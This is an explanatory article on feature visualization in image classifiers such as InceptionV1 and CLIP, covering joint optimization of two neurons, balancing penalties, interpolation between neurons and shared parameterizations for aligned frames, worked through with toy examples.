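# Visualizing how neurons in image models combine: joint objectives, interpolation and faceted feature visualization

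## How an image is optimized to excite a neuron

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher chooses part of a trained network, usually a single neuron, and runs an optimizer that changes an image in small steps until that part responds strongly. The resulting image is an artificial example of the pattern that the part responds to. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the idea as activation maximization, and both names are still in use.

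A simpler way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest responses. But a photograph contains many things at once. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a neuron that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could be the cause. An optimized image is less ambiguous because the optimizer put each thing in it to raise the neuron's response.

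### Units, channels and layers

An image network is a chain of layers. The first layer takes in pixel values, each later layer computes its numbers from the one before, and the last outputs the network's answer, such as a score for each of 1000 kinds of object. Each number in a layer is the output of one unit, which multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and, in most of these networks, replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is called the ReLU (rectified linear unit). Training sets the weights, and feature visualization does not change them.

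A convolutional layer applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position of the image. This produces a grid of units, called a channel, that respond to the same pattern in different places. Many of the best-known feature visualizations come from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this network, built for that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1000 categories. It takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels, and its layer 4a outputs 14 × 14 × 512 numbers, which makes 100,352 units but only 512 channels. Because the units in a channel differ only in which patch of the image feeds them, researchers usually study the whole channel and call it a neuron. For example, 4e:55 means channel 55 of layer 4e.

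Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made pictures for every channel of this network in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The pictures grow more complex with depth. Google Research's short announcement of the work, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), gives the order as edges, textures, patterns, and then parts of objects.

A layer's response to an image can also be described as a point in space, which is useful when more than one neuron is involved. If a layer had just two neurons, an image that excites the first to 3 and leaves the second at 0 would be the point (3, 0), and an image that excites both to 2 would be the point (2, 2). Activation space has one axis for every neuron in the layer, so layer 4a has 512 axes if each channel is reduced to a single number, such as its average over all positions. Exciting one neuron moves the point along one axis. Exciting a mixture of neurons moves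 it in a slanted direction, which an optimizer can do just as easily.

Studies disagree on whether the axes, which each correspond to a single neuron, are easier to interpret than other directions. One early study of neural networks found random directions as meaningful as the axes, while a later one found the axes interpretable more often. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but at a lower rate than single neurons.

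### The optimization loop

The optimizer maximizes an objective, which can be the response of one unit at one position, the response of a whole channel summed over positions, or the score for one output class. It can also be the sum of squared responses across an entire layer, which produces the pictures known as DeepDream. Most pictures in the 2017 article use the channel objective. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that with this objective, every part of the image lies near the centre of some unit's patch, so copies of the preferred pattern, such as an eye, fill the image even if the neuron needs only one.

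With the objective chosen, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the response $a(x)$, where $x$ stands for all the pixel values.
3. Work backwards through the layers to find, for every pixel, how much the response would change if that pixel changed slightly. These numbers together form the gradient $\partial a/\partial x$.
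4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the response, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with a step size $\epsilon$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Training a network uses the same backward calculation, but there the images stay fixed and the weights change.

As a toy example of the loop, suppose an image has two pixels and a unit's response to it is $a = 2x_1 - x_2$. The gradient is $(2, -1)$ everywhere. The starting image (0.1, 0.1) gives a response of 0.1. One step of size 0.1 changes the image to (0.3, 0.0) and raises the response to 0.6. The next gives (0.5, −0.1) and 1.1, and each further step adds another 0.5 to the response. The image looks more and more like the unit's weights, bright in the first pixel and dark in the second. Its norm also grows without limit, so Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step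 to the average norm of the images in their dataset. They stopped when the response no longer rose by much.

For a unit deep in a network, the gradient changes from step to step as units in earlier layers switch on and off, and the unit's activation may have many separate peaks. Erhan and colleagues tested this by starting from nine different noise images per unit, in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, but they could not say whether they had been lucky or whether each unit had one dominant peak. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same tendency as a drawback, because a neuron may respond to several quite different things and repeated runs keep producing the same one.

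### Why the plain loop gives noise, and the usual remedies

On a large network trained on photographs, the loop as it stands produces images that people can't recognise. When Nguyen and colleagues ran it on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early image classifier AlexNet, the network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it is meaningless high-frequency noise. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers to adjust, and nothing in the objective favours changes that make the image look like a photograph. Many tiny, unrelated changes can add up to a huge response. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones also contribute, because they leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the loop copies into the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this effect is important but say they do not fully understand why the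 noise forms.

The general remedy is regularization, which means adding any pressure toward images that people can read. In its simplest form, the optimizer maximizes $a(x) - R(x)$, where the penalty $R$ grows with, for example, the differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty suppresses noise, but it also suppresses edges, which a neuron may respond to. Three other remedies have become standard.

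Before each step, the program applies small **random transformations** to the image by shifting, rescaling or rotating it. Noise that excites the neuron only at one exact pixel alignment then stops exciting it, while an eye or a curve still does. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent either way, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

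**A Fourier parameterization with decorrelated colours.** A parameterization is the set of numbers the optimizer changes to alter the image. In the plain loop these are the pixel values; in a Fourier parameterization they are the strengths of wave patterns, from broad to fine, that add up to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert scaled the waves so that all carry equal energy, which slows the growth of fine grain relative to broad shapes. They also undid the correlation between colours that they had measured in the training photographs.

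The second remedy, a new parameterization, leaves the objective and the positions of its peaks unchanged. It changes the size of each peak's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the optimizer reaches that peak, which affects the odds of ending there. It is less clear whether the new parameterization leads to different images or only reaches the same ones sooner. The 2017 article has evidence for both. The ordinary loop was still improving after exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was only slow, but the Fourier version reduced high-frequency patterns even without any other regularizer. In practice, the article combines the Fourier version with random transformations and runs 2560 steps per image.

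**Learned image generators.** A second network is trained to turn a short code into a realistic image, and the optimizer changes only the code. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* introduced this approach in 2016, and its images look almost like photographs. However, a viewer cannot be sure which details come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

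That last worry is reasonable, though Nguyen and colleagues tested their own generator, which works from a code of 4096 numbers, and found that it could also draw blurred and cut-up images when the network under study required them. The same worry applies, to a lesser degree, to every remedy. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints in general may introduce biases from outside the model, and proposes a replacement.

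Recent papers otherwise still use this method. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise and transforms the image at random at every step, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimizes in a Fourier basis. Both apply the method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a variant that keeps the strength of every wave constant and optimizes only the phases, which determine where the crests fall.

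### Neurons that respond to more than one thing

Even a clean picture can mislead if it doesn't show everything that excites the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues cite a face detector in CaffeNet that responds to both human and lion faces. Each distinct kind of image that excites a neuron is a facet of that neuron.

Facets became much harder to ignore with CLIP, the other network that matters most for combined pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text, with no fixed categories. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Each training batch contains 32,768 images and their captions, which allows more than a billion possible pairings. Training adjusts the weights so that each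 image's list is similar to its own caption's list and dissimilar to the others. The image network comes in eight sizes and designs. Most work on its neurons uses RN50x4, a convolutional version with about four times the compute of the common ResNet-50 design. The researchers who studied those neurons had trouble getting feature visualization to work at all on the largest versions.

Captions name people, places and jokes as well as objects, and the pictures themselves often contain text. The neurons reflect this. OpenAI reported one in RN50x4 that responds to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the full study, compares it with neuron 483 of InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text. A single optimized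 image could hardly show everything the Spider-Man neuron responds to, since that includes photographs, drawings and words.

Those facets share a theme that can be named, but some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is 4e:55 in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and states explicitly that no subtle shared feature lies behind the combination. Deciding that a neuron is polysemantic takes human judgement about whether the things it responds to are related. Polysemantic neurons are not rare. The CLIP study sorted 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76 percent interpretable, 18 percent polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6 percent neither.

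### What a picture of one neuron leaves out

When neuron 4e:55 responds, its activation alone does not show whether the image contains a cat or a car. Later layers of InceptionV1 still distinguish the two, so the difference must lie largely in the activations of other neurons. Other neurons also matter when a neuron responds to only one kind of thing, because each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum over many neurons, and any real photograph excites many of them at once. A photograph is a point in activation space with hundreds of coordinates, and the optimized image for a single neuron shows how to make one of them large.

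Optimizing an image to excite one neuron also changes the activations of others. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimized for the output "hartebeest" (an African antelope) is likely to excite "impala" as well, sometimes more strongly than the intended target. An image made for one neuron therefore also reflects others, and it does not show which ones or how much each contributed.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reasoned in their 2017 article that if single neurons are not the right way to understand a network, combinations of neurons are the natural next thing to visualize. The same loop can do this if the objective rewards two neurons in the same image. They presented this joint optimization as a way to get a sense of how neurons interact, but wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions in activation space. Their examples combined a handful of neurons,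 although by their own account hundreds of directions interact.

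## Asking one image to excite two neurons

If $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ are the responses of two neurons to an image $x$, the simplest joint objective is their sum:

$$J(x) = a(x) + b(x)$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each step of the loop follows both neurons' gradients at once. The rest of the loop stays the same, and the change takes one extra line of code. Lucent, a feature visualization library for PyTorch, lets users add, subtract, multiply and divide objectives, and its tutorial adds two channels of InceptionV1 "to see the interaction of two neurons".

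A collection of photographs is a poor substitute for optimizing an image, because it may contain none that excites both neurons strongly. *Feature Visualization* gives as one reason for optimizing images that a researcher can find out how an example would have to change for one more neuron to respond.

### The sum as a single direction

When both neurons belong to the same layer, the sum has a simple geometric meaning. Let $h(x)$ be the layer's point in activation space, and let $v$ be the vector with a 1 in the places of the two chosen neurons and a 0 everywhere else. Then

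$$a(x) + b(x) = h(x)\cdot v = \sqrt{2}\;h(x)\cdot u, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The vector $u$ has length 1, so $h(x)\cdot u$ is the projection of the point onto $u$, which runs halfway between the two neurons' axes. The constant $\sqrt{2}$ doesn't change which image scores highest, so the optimizer pushes the point as far as it can in this direction.

In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, the image at (3, 0) scores 3 and the image at (2, 2) scores 4. But an image at (4, 0) also scores 4, even though one neuron is inactive. The objective depends only on the total activation, not on how evenly the two neurons share it, and this causes most of the problems with joint optimization.

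Unequal weights, as in $w_a\,a(x) + w_b\,b(x)$, tilt the direction toward one axis. Lucent has a built-in objective that takes a separate weight for each channel of a layer. Interpolation is based on a series of images with gradually changing weights.

The sum also works for neurons in different layers, but the geometry doesn't apply because the two neurons don't share an activation space. One notebook for Lucid, a library whose examples reproduce some of the 2017 results, adds the objectives for channel 4b:111, labelled "large fluffy", and channel 4a:476, labelled "art".

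### Black and white plus mosaic

The best-known example in the 2017 article adds a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics, and the optimized image is a black-and-white mosaic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared this with arithmetic on word vectors, the lists of numbers that programs such as Word2Vec learn for each word from large amounts of text. In a famous Word2Vec result, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". They also mentioned that similar arithmetic works on the internal codes of image generators.

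Adding two neurons' directions only partly resembles word arithmetic. Word arithmetic ends by looking up the word whose vector is nearest to the result. An optimizer searches for the image whose activations go furthest along the summed direction, and those activations can lie well away from that direction. For example, an image with activations (4, 4) lies exactly along the summed direction and scores 8, while an image at (10, 0) lies 45 degrees away from it and scores 10.

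The black-and-white mosaic probably came out well because one neuron responds to colour and the other to pattern, and a pattern can lose its colour and stay recognisable. Most of the candidates listed in the Lucid notebook are similarly easy to combine, because they are textures or styles that can spread over almost anything. Besides a "B/W" channel (4a:479), there are channels for pointillist dots, brush strokes, frames, wavy lines, lattices and arcs, and only a couple for parts of things, such as bird beaks and shoulders. The example therefore shows that a sum can blend two features, but it is weak evidence of how often this would work for two arbitrary neurons.

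### Side by side or in the same place

With a channel objective, two features can also share an image without touching. Averaged over the $P$ positions of the layer's grid, as in Lucent's *Native Objectives*, the joint objective for two channels is

$$J(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big(a_p(x) + b_p(x)\big)$$

This formula doesn't require the two channels to respond at the same position. Suppose a grid has four positions, and each channel reaches 10 on a patch that shows its own pattern and 0 on a patch that shows the other's. An image with two patches of each kind gives both channels an average of 5, for a total of 10. If both channels respond at 8 to a hybrid pattern, an image full of hybrids scores 16, and the features fuse. If the best hybrid gets only 3 from each channel, an image full of hybrids scores 6, so the image with separate patches scores higher.

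An image that shows only channel $a$'s pattern scores 10, the same as the collage. If $a$ could reach 11 on its own patches, that image would score 11 and the collage 10.5. The plain sum therefore never scores a collage higher than an image that repeats the stronger pattern everywhere. Collages can still arise because each region of the image starts from its own patch of noise and climbs to a nearby peak. Once a region has settled on an eye, its response would have to fall before it could become a tile.

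A researcher can rule out a collage in early layers by using the neuron objective, which measures each channel at a single position (the centre by default in Lucent). Both responses then have to come from the same patch of the image, which is small in those layers. Deeper units have patches large enough for two whole objects, and an output class unit depends on the entire image, so a bird beside a table remains possible.

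### Why one neuron can take over

Two toy cases show how an image optimized to excite two neurons can fail to excite one of them. In both, the image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The image must stay on the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, because otherwise the responses could grow without limit. Erhan and colleagues similarly fixed the norm of their images.

Suppose two neurons respond to a two-pixel image of unit length with $a = 10x_1$ and $b = 2x_2$. Optimized alone, $a$ reaches 10 at (1, 0) and $b$ reaches 2 at (0, 1). Their sum is largest where the image points the same way as the gradient (10, 2), which is at (0.98, 0.20). There $a$ is 9.8, or 98 percent of its maximum, and $b$ is 0.39, or 20 percent of its maximum. A viewer would see the pattern for $a$ with a faint trace of the pattern for $b$. The two patterns use different pixels, so they do not conflict. The imbalance comes from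 scale, because the same change in a pixel raises $a$ five times as much as it raises $b$. Dividing each response by its own maximum changes the objective to $x_1 + x_2$, which is largest at (0.71, 0.71), where both neurons reach 71 percent of their maximums.

Now take the squared pair $a = 10x_1^2$ and $b = 9x_2^2$. The scales are almost equal, but the sum drops $b$ completely. On the circle $x_2^2 = 1 - x_1^2$, so

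$$a + b = 10x_1^2 + 9(1 - x_1^2) = 9 + x_1^2$$

The sum is largest when $x_1$ is 1 or −1, where $a = 10$ and $b = 0$. The halfway image (0.71, 0.71) gives 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, which is lower. Dividing each response by its maximum doesn't help either. The objective becomes $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which equals 1 for every allowed image, so the optimizer stays where it started, and even a slight change in the weights sends it all the way to one end. Maximizing the smaller of the two responses does work. The optimizer raises whichever response is lower until $10x_1^2 = 9x_2^2$, at $x_1^2 = 9/19$. Both neurons then respond at 90/19, or about 4.74.

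The two pairs differ in how much of one neuron's activation must be given up to increase the other's. If each possible image is a point with coordinates $(a, b)$, the linear pair traces a quarter of an ellipse that bulges away from the origin. Near the end where $a$ is at its maximum, giving up 2 percent of that maximum raises $b$ to 20 percent of its own, so the best total lies partway along the curve. The squared pair traces a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 9). Each unit of $a$ given up adds 0.9 units of $b$, so no point in between has a higher total than the better end. If the curve sagged toward the origin, the halfway images would be worse still, and no weights would produce a blend.

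Maximizing the sum of two neurons' responses produces a blend when giving up a small fraction of one response gains a larger fraction of the other. Otherwise, it selects one neuron. In a real image, the neurons should blend when both features fit on the same pixels, like greyness and tiles, but not when the features compete for those pixels, like a cat's face and the front of a car. The relative scale of the responses determines how far a blend leans towards one neuron, or which neuron is selected if they don't blend.

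A neuron can also drop out of the optimization when its weighted total is negative. The ReLU then outputs zero, and small changes to the image leave it at zero, so the optimizer gets no gradient from that neuron. Lucid's notebooks use channel values from before the ReLU, which still change with the image.

### Reading the scores

Scores in Lucid's introductory tutorial allow a rough check of whether one image can excite two InceptionV1 channels. After 512 optimization steps, channel 4a:476 reaches 1151 when optimized alone, channel 4a:465 reaches 1785, and the joint image scores 2312. If the solo scores are close to the most that each channel can reach under these settings, then 465 contributed at most 1785 to the joint score, and 476 contributed at least 527, which is 46 percent of its solo score. By the same subtraction, 465 kept at least 65 percent of its solo score, so the joint image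 excites both channels to a fair degree.

The cross-layer pair is harder to judge. The fluffy channel scores 791 alone and the art channel 1147, while the joint image scores 1273, only 126 more than art alone. With that total, the fluffy channel could have fallen to 16 percent of its solo score, or it could have kept nearly all of it while the art channel's score dropped. To find out, one would have to run the finished image through the network again and read the two responses separately.

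Each score comes from a single run, but chance seems to matter little, since channel 476 alone scores nearly the same in both notebooks (1147 and 1151). The settings matter a great deal, since the same channel reaches 2420 without random transformations. Solo and joint scores are therefore comparable only if both images went through the same transformations.

### The 2016 remedy

A year before *Feature Visualization*, the supplement to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* described the same experiment on pairs of output neurons in CaffeNet. It used a learned image generator and presented the work as creative art. Simply adding the second neuron's objective often let one neuron dominate the search. In the supplement's example, the "bell pepper" neuron is easier to excite than the "candle" neuron, so the final image shows only a bell pepper.

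The remedy was a penalty on the difference between the two responses:

$$\widehat{\mathbf{y}}^{l} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{y}^{l}} \Big(\Phi_{h1}(G_l(\mathbf{y}^{l})) + \Phi_{h2}(G_l(\mathbf{y}^{l})) - \lambda \lVert\mathbf{y}^{l}\rVert - \gamma \lVert\Phi_{h1}(G_l(\mathbf{y}^{l})) - \Phi_{h2}(G_l(\mathbf{y}^{l}))\rVert\Big)$$

$\mathbf{y}^l$ is the code that the optimizer changes, and $G_l$ is the generator that turns the code into an image. The superscript $l$ is the layer of CaffeNet whose activity the generator learned to turn back into images. $\Phi_{h1}$ and $\Phi_{h2}$ are the responses of the two neurons. The $\lambda$ term keeps the code small, as it does for a single neuron, and the $\gamma$ term is new.

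Since each response is one number, the last norm is the absolute difference, and the formula's neuron terms are $a + b - \gamma|a - b|$. When $a$ is larger, this equals $(1-\gamma)a + (1+\gamma)b$. The penalty thus moves weight from the stronger neuron to the weaker one, and the weights swap when the order does. At $\gamma = 1$ the expression becomes exactly twice the smaller response, so the 2016 remedy is closely related to the max-min objective from the toy case. In the squared pair, any $\gamma$ above 1/19, or about 0.05, changes the image from one with only $a$ to one where both neurons respond at 4.74.

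The penalty also has a weakness, because equal responses can be different fractions of the two neurons' maximums. In the linear pair, the responses are equal at $x_1 = 0.20$ and $x_2 = 0.98$, where both are 1.96. That is 98 percent of $b$'s maximum but only 20 percent of $a$'s, so the image now shows almost only what excites $b$. It is safer to divide each response by its neuron's maximum before balancing them. The shares below are the fraction of its maximum that each neuron reaches, with $a$ listed before $b$.

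| Objective | Linear pair | Squared pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 98%, 20% | 100%, 0% |
| Sum after dividing by the maxima | 71%, 71% | every split ties |
| Smaller of the two responses | 20%, 98% | 47%, 53% |
| Smaller after dividing by the maxima | 71%, 71% | 50%, 50% |

Output neurons of one classifier probably have more similar scales than channels from different layers, so the raw penalty would be less risky in the 2016 setting than it looks in the linear pair.

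### Bramblings and candles

With the penalty, the 2016 team made two series of about 30 pictures, pairing one fixed neuron with many partners in each. The fixed neuron was "brambling", a small finch, in one series and "candles" in the other.

Some of the brambling pictures separate colour from shape. Goldfish plus brambling gives a red brambling, and spider monkey plus brambling gives a yellow spider monkey, so the partner can supply either the colour or the body. Others are hybrids that no photograph would show, such as a brambling with a gazelle's horns. In a third group, both things stay distinct and share a scene. Dining table plus brambling gives a bird on a table, and apron plus brambling gives an apron with a bird printed on it.

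The candle series contains the more surprising results. American lobster plus candles gives people eating lobster from a plate, rather than a lobster on fire. Prison plus candles gives the outside of a prison at night. The 2016 supplement describes these images as new facets of the neurons, which single-neuron optimization had not revealed. Nguyen and colleagues later listed optimizing for pairs of neurons among the methods for revealing facets. Their example is a castle that seems to be on fire and a candle on a piano, two very different images that both strongly excite "candles".

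The pictures support a modest version of this. If the "candles" neuron responds strongly to the castle image, then it responds to something other than a candle on a plain background, whatever the partner neuron does. But the coherence of a dinner scene may owe more to the generator than to CaffeNet, because the generator learned from ImageNet photographs and may well have picked up from them that lobsters lie on plates and birds perch on things. It is therefore unclear whether such a blend shows that the classifier itself combines the two features. The supplement gives pictures but no response values for the pairs, and it leaves much of the judgement to the reader on the ground that art is subjective.

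### Raising one neuron while lowering another

A joint objective can also subtract one neuron's activation from another's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest maximizing the "impala" neuron while minimizing the "hartebeest" neuron to learn how a network tells the two similar antelopes apart. In activation space, this is again a single direction, positive along the impala axis and negative along the hartebeest axis.

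A small example shows the effect of subtracting one neuron from another. On the same circle as before, let impala $= 3x_1 + x_2$ and hartebeest $= 3x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for the antelope body and $x_2$ for what distinguishes the impala, which the 2016 supplement describes as longer horns and yellower skin. Optimizing impala alone gives the image (0.95, 0.32). The impala neuron responds at 3.16 and the hartebeest neuron at 2.53, so the image mostly shows what the two animals share. Subtracting hartebeest from impala gives $2x_2$, which is largest at (0, 1). That image contains only the distinguishing feature, so it shows the contrast well but is a poor picture of an impala, and the impala response drops to 1.

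Optimizing a class probability works like subtracting every other class at once. A classifier converts its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all of them. Raising the logarithm of one probability therefore raises that class's score and lowers every other score in proportion to its current probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images from raw scores, and noted that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to suppress the alternatives. But Nguyen and colleagues prefer the logarithm of the probability, because its images show what is specific to the target. The 2016 team had tried probabilities for near-identical classes such as Indian and African elephants, and reported distinct patterns, but called the result preliminary and did not show the images.

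### Taking turns in three dimensions

A more recent method avoids adding the neurons. In *DAM*, Tan (2024) studied classifiers of point clouds, which represent each object as a set of points in space, here 1024. The classifier was PointNet, trained on the 40 object categories of ModelNet40. Tan generated shapes with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of 250 steps. Each step also moves the points slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's response to the target class.

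The diffusion model's input includes the name of only one class, so Tan alternated between the two targets, using the class label and nudge for one on even steps and for the other on odd steps. The resulting shapes combine parts of both objects: a flat car body with wings on either side, a table with a backrest, and a cone with the top of a bottle.

Alternation on its own is no cure for domination. Two small steps, one along each gradient, move the points almost exactly as far as one step along the sum, so a neuron on a larger scale would still pull harder. What probably helps in this case is that the nudges follow the logarithm of each class probability. When only two classes have any real probability and their scores differ by $d$, the sum of the two logarithms is

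$$-\log(1 + e^{-d}) - \log(1 + e^{d})$$

This is highest when $d = 0$ and falls roughly as $-|d|$ as the scores move apart. It behaves much like the 2016 penalty, although Tan did not add a penalty.

Tan also offers the fused shapes as evidence of which features matter for each class. If a car acquires wings, the classifier presumably relies on wings to recognise an airplane. But the diffusion model has learned the classes too. When Tan tested an older diffusion model, the classifier recognised 3.8 percent of the generated shapes as the intended class when the model had no label, and 70.2 percent when it had one. The label clearly makes a large difference, so a model that receives the label "airplane" on every other step could add wings with little help from the classifier.

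### Sums of many neurons since 2025

Sums have since turned up as a component inside larger methods. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* first identifies the set $U$ of neurons that contribute most to a given prediction, and then optimizes one image to excite all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \sum_{j \in U} \big[f(x')\big]_j$$

In this formula, $f(x')$ is the list of activations in the chosen layer. The result is a "concept image" that represents what the contributing neurons encode together. Geometrically, the objective extends the two-neuron case to more axes. It projects the activations onto the direction that gives every neuron in $U$ a weight of 1 and every other neuron a weight of 0. Because the weights are equal, neurons with large activations can dominate the others, just as $a$ does in the linear pair. The risk grows with the number of neurons,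 since more features must share the same pixels.

Much of the other recent work has tried to make better pictures of one unit at a time. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, two 2025 methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, optimize the prompt of a text-to-image diffusion model, which then generates the image. The paper reports that such methods lose information, and lose more for units inside a network. Using a prompt for a pair of neurons would add another difficulty, because a model that can draw almost any described scene will find a plausible way to combine two things whether or not the network under study has a way to combine them.

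The plain sum is now used mostly for exploring. Youngjin Shin's interactive playground *Feature Visualization*, which reproduces the article of the same name, covers more than 1500 units of InceptionV1. It offers "Joint" as one of six objectives, alongside those for single channels, whole layers and output classes.

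## Interpolating between two neurons in aligned frames

A joint picture shows a single mixture of two neurons, and a viewer has only the two solo pictures to compare it with. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore also made rows of pictures in which the objective shifts in small steps from one neuron to the other. Each picture in such a row is a frame. With $N$ frames numbered from 0, the objective of frame $i$ is

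$$J_i(x_i) = (1-t_i)\,a(x_i) + t_i\,b(x_i), \qquad t_i = \frac{i}{N-1}$$

The first frame ($t = 0$) shows neuron $a$ alone, and the last ($t = 1$) shows neuron $b$ alone. With six frames, $t$ takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

If both neurons belong to the same layer, frame $i$ pushes the layer's activations along the direction with weight $1-t_i$ on the first neuron's axis and $t_i$ on the second's. This direction turns from the first axis to the second over the row, but not quite evenly. With six frames, its angles from the first axis are 0, 14, 34, 56, 76 and 90 degrees.

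The 2017 article compares these rows to interpolation in the latent space of a generative model, the space of codes from which the model generates images. The codes for successive frames lie along a line in that space, so neighbouring frames usually look alike. But in feature visualization, each frame starts from its own noise and is optimized separately to its own local maximum, and the formula above has no term linking it to its neighbours.

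### Why separate frames do not line up

Under the channel objective, an eye in the top left corner scores about as much as the same eye in the bottom right. Many layouts therefore score about equally well, and the starting noise determines which one the optimizer reaches. Lucid's interpolation notebook demonstrates this with channel 4a:460. It optimizes five images for the same objective, with stronger starting noise than usual, and gets five different layouts.

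In an interpolation, the objective also changes between frames. If an eye disappears from one corner and a swirl appears in another, a viewer can't tell whether the new weight or the new noise is responsible. According to *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah, 2018), the differences in layout swamp the much smaller differences that a slight change of objective makes. The frames flicker when played as an animation.

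A viewer can still compare the kinds of shapes in unaligned frames, but cannot follow a particular shape from one frame to the next. For example, in the notebook's first row of five frames, the second has a weight of 0.75 on channel 4a:476, the "art" channel, and 0.25 on 4a:460. Its art pattern already includes ovals.

### A part that all frames share

The 2018 article changes the parameterization so that the frames have some of their numbers in common. Frame $i$ is

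$$P^i = \sigma\big(P^i_{\text{unique}} + P_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

$P^i_{\text{unique}}$ is a full-resolution array specific to frame $i$. $P_{\text{shared}}$ usually has a lower resolution and is the same for every frame. The logistic sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the result is a valid colour value.

The shared part changes how the optimizer moves, but it doesn't change any frame's objective or rule out any image, since a frame's unique part can cancel whatever the shared part adds. The gradient for each number in the shared part is the sum of the contributions from all frames. Suppose the starting noise leads five frames toward an eye in the top left and one frame toward an eye in the bottom right. The shared part then begins to form an eye in the top left of all six. Strengthening that faint eye may well be the quickest way to raise the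 sixth frame's response.

The shared part enlarges the basins of attraction of the aligned solutions (see the first section). The unaligned solutions still exist and score as high as before.

### The toy problem, step by step

The 2018 article illustrates the argument with two variables, $x$ and $y$, which play the role of two frames. An optimizer minimizes the same function of each:

$$L(z) = (z^2 - 1)^2$$

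This function is zero at $z = 1$ and $z = -1$, with a hump at $z = 0$. The two low points can represent two layouts, such as an eye on the left and an eye on the right. A pair of variables has four solutions, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and only the first two are aligned. A variable optimized on its own goes to 1 if it starts above zero and to −1 if it starts below. From random starts, two variables therefore end at the same value half the time, and six would all do so in only one run out of 32.

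Take the start $x = 0.5$, $y = -0.1$. The gradient of $L$ is $4z(z^2-1)$, so with a step size of 0.05 each step changes a variable by

$$\Delta z = 0.2\,z\,(1 - z^2)$$

The first step adds 0.075 to $x$ and subtracts 0.0198 from $y$. Both move away from the hump, and they end at (1, −1).

Now $x = u + s$ and $y = v + s$, where $s$ is the shared number, and the optimizer changes $u$, $v$ and $s$ with the same step size. In the first step, $u$ rises by 0.075 and $v$ falls by 0.0198, as before. The gradient for $s$ is the sum of the gradients for $u$ and $v$, so $s$ rises by 0.075 − 0.0198 = 0.0552. So $x$ rises by 0.1302, and $y$ rises by 0.0354 although its own gradient points down. Two steps later, $y$ has crossed zero.

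| Step | Separate: $x$, $y$ | With a shared number: $x$, $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, −0.100 | 0.500, −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.575, −0.120 | 0.630, −0.065 |
| 2 | 0.652, −0.143 | 0.769, −0.014 |
| 3 | 0.727, −0.172 | 0.892, 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.796, −0.205 | 0.973, 0.096 |
| End | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

For given gradients, the sum $x + y$ moves three times as fast as it would without the shared number $s$, because $u$ and $v$ together contribute 0.0552 and $s$ contributes 0.0552 twice. The difference $x - y$ moves at the same speed as it would without $s$, because $s$ cancels out. By the same calculation, with six frames and one full-resolution shared part, the frames' average moves seven times as fast, while the speed of their differences from the average doesn't change.

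Sharing does not always align the two variables. From (0.3, −0.3), the two gradients are equal and opposite, so the shared number $s$ never changes and the variables end at the unaligned solution (1, −1). From (1, −0.8), both variables have nearly settled, and $s$ only makes them wobble before they reach the same solution.

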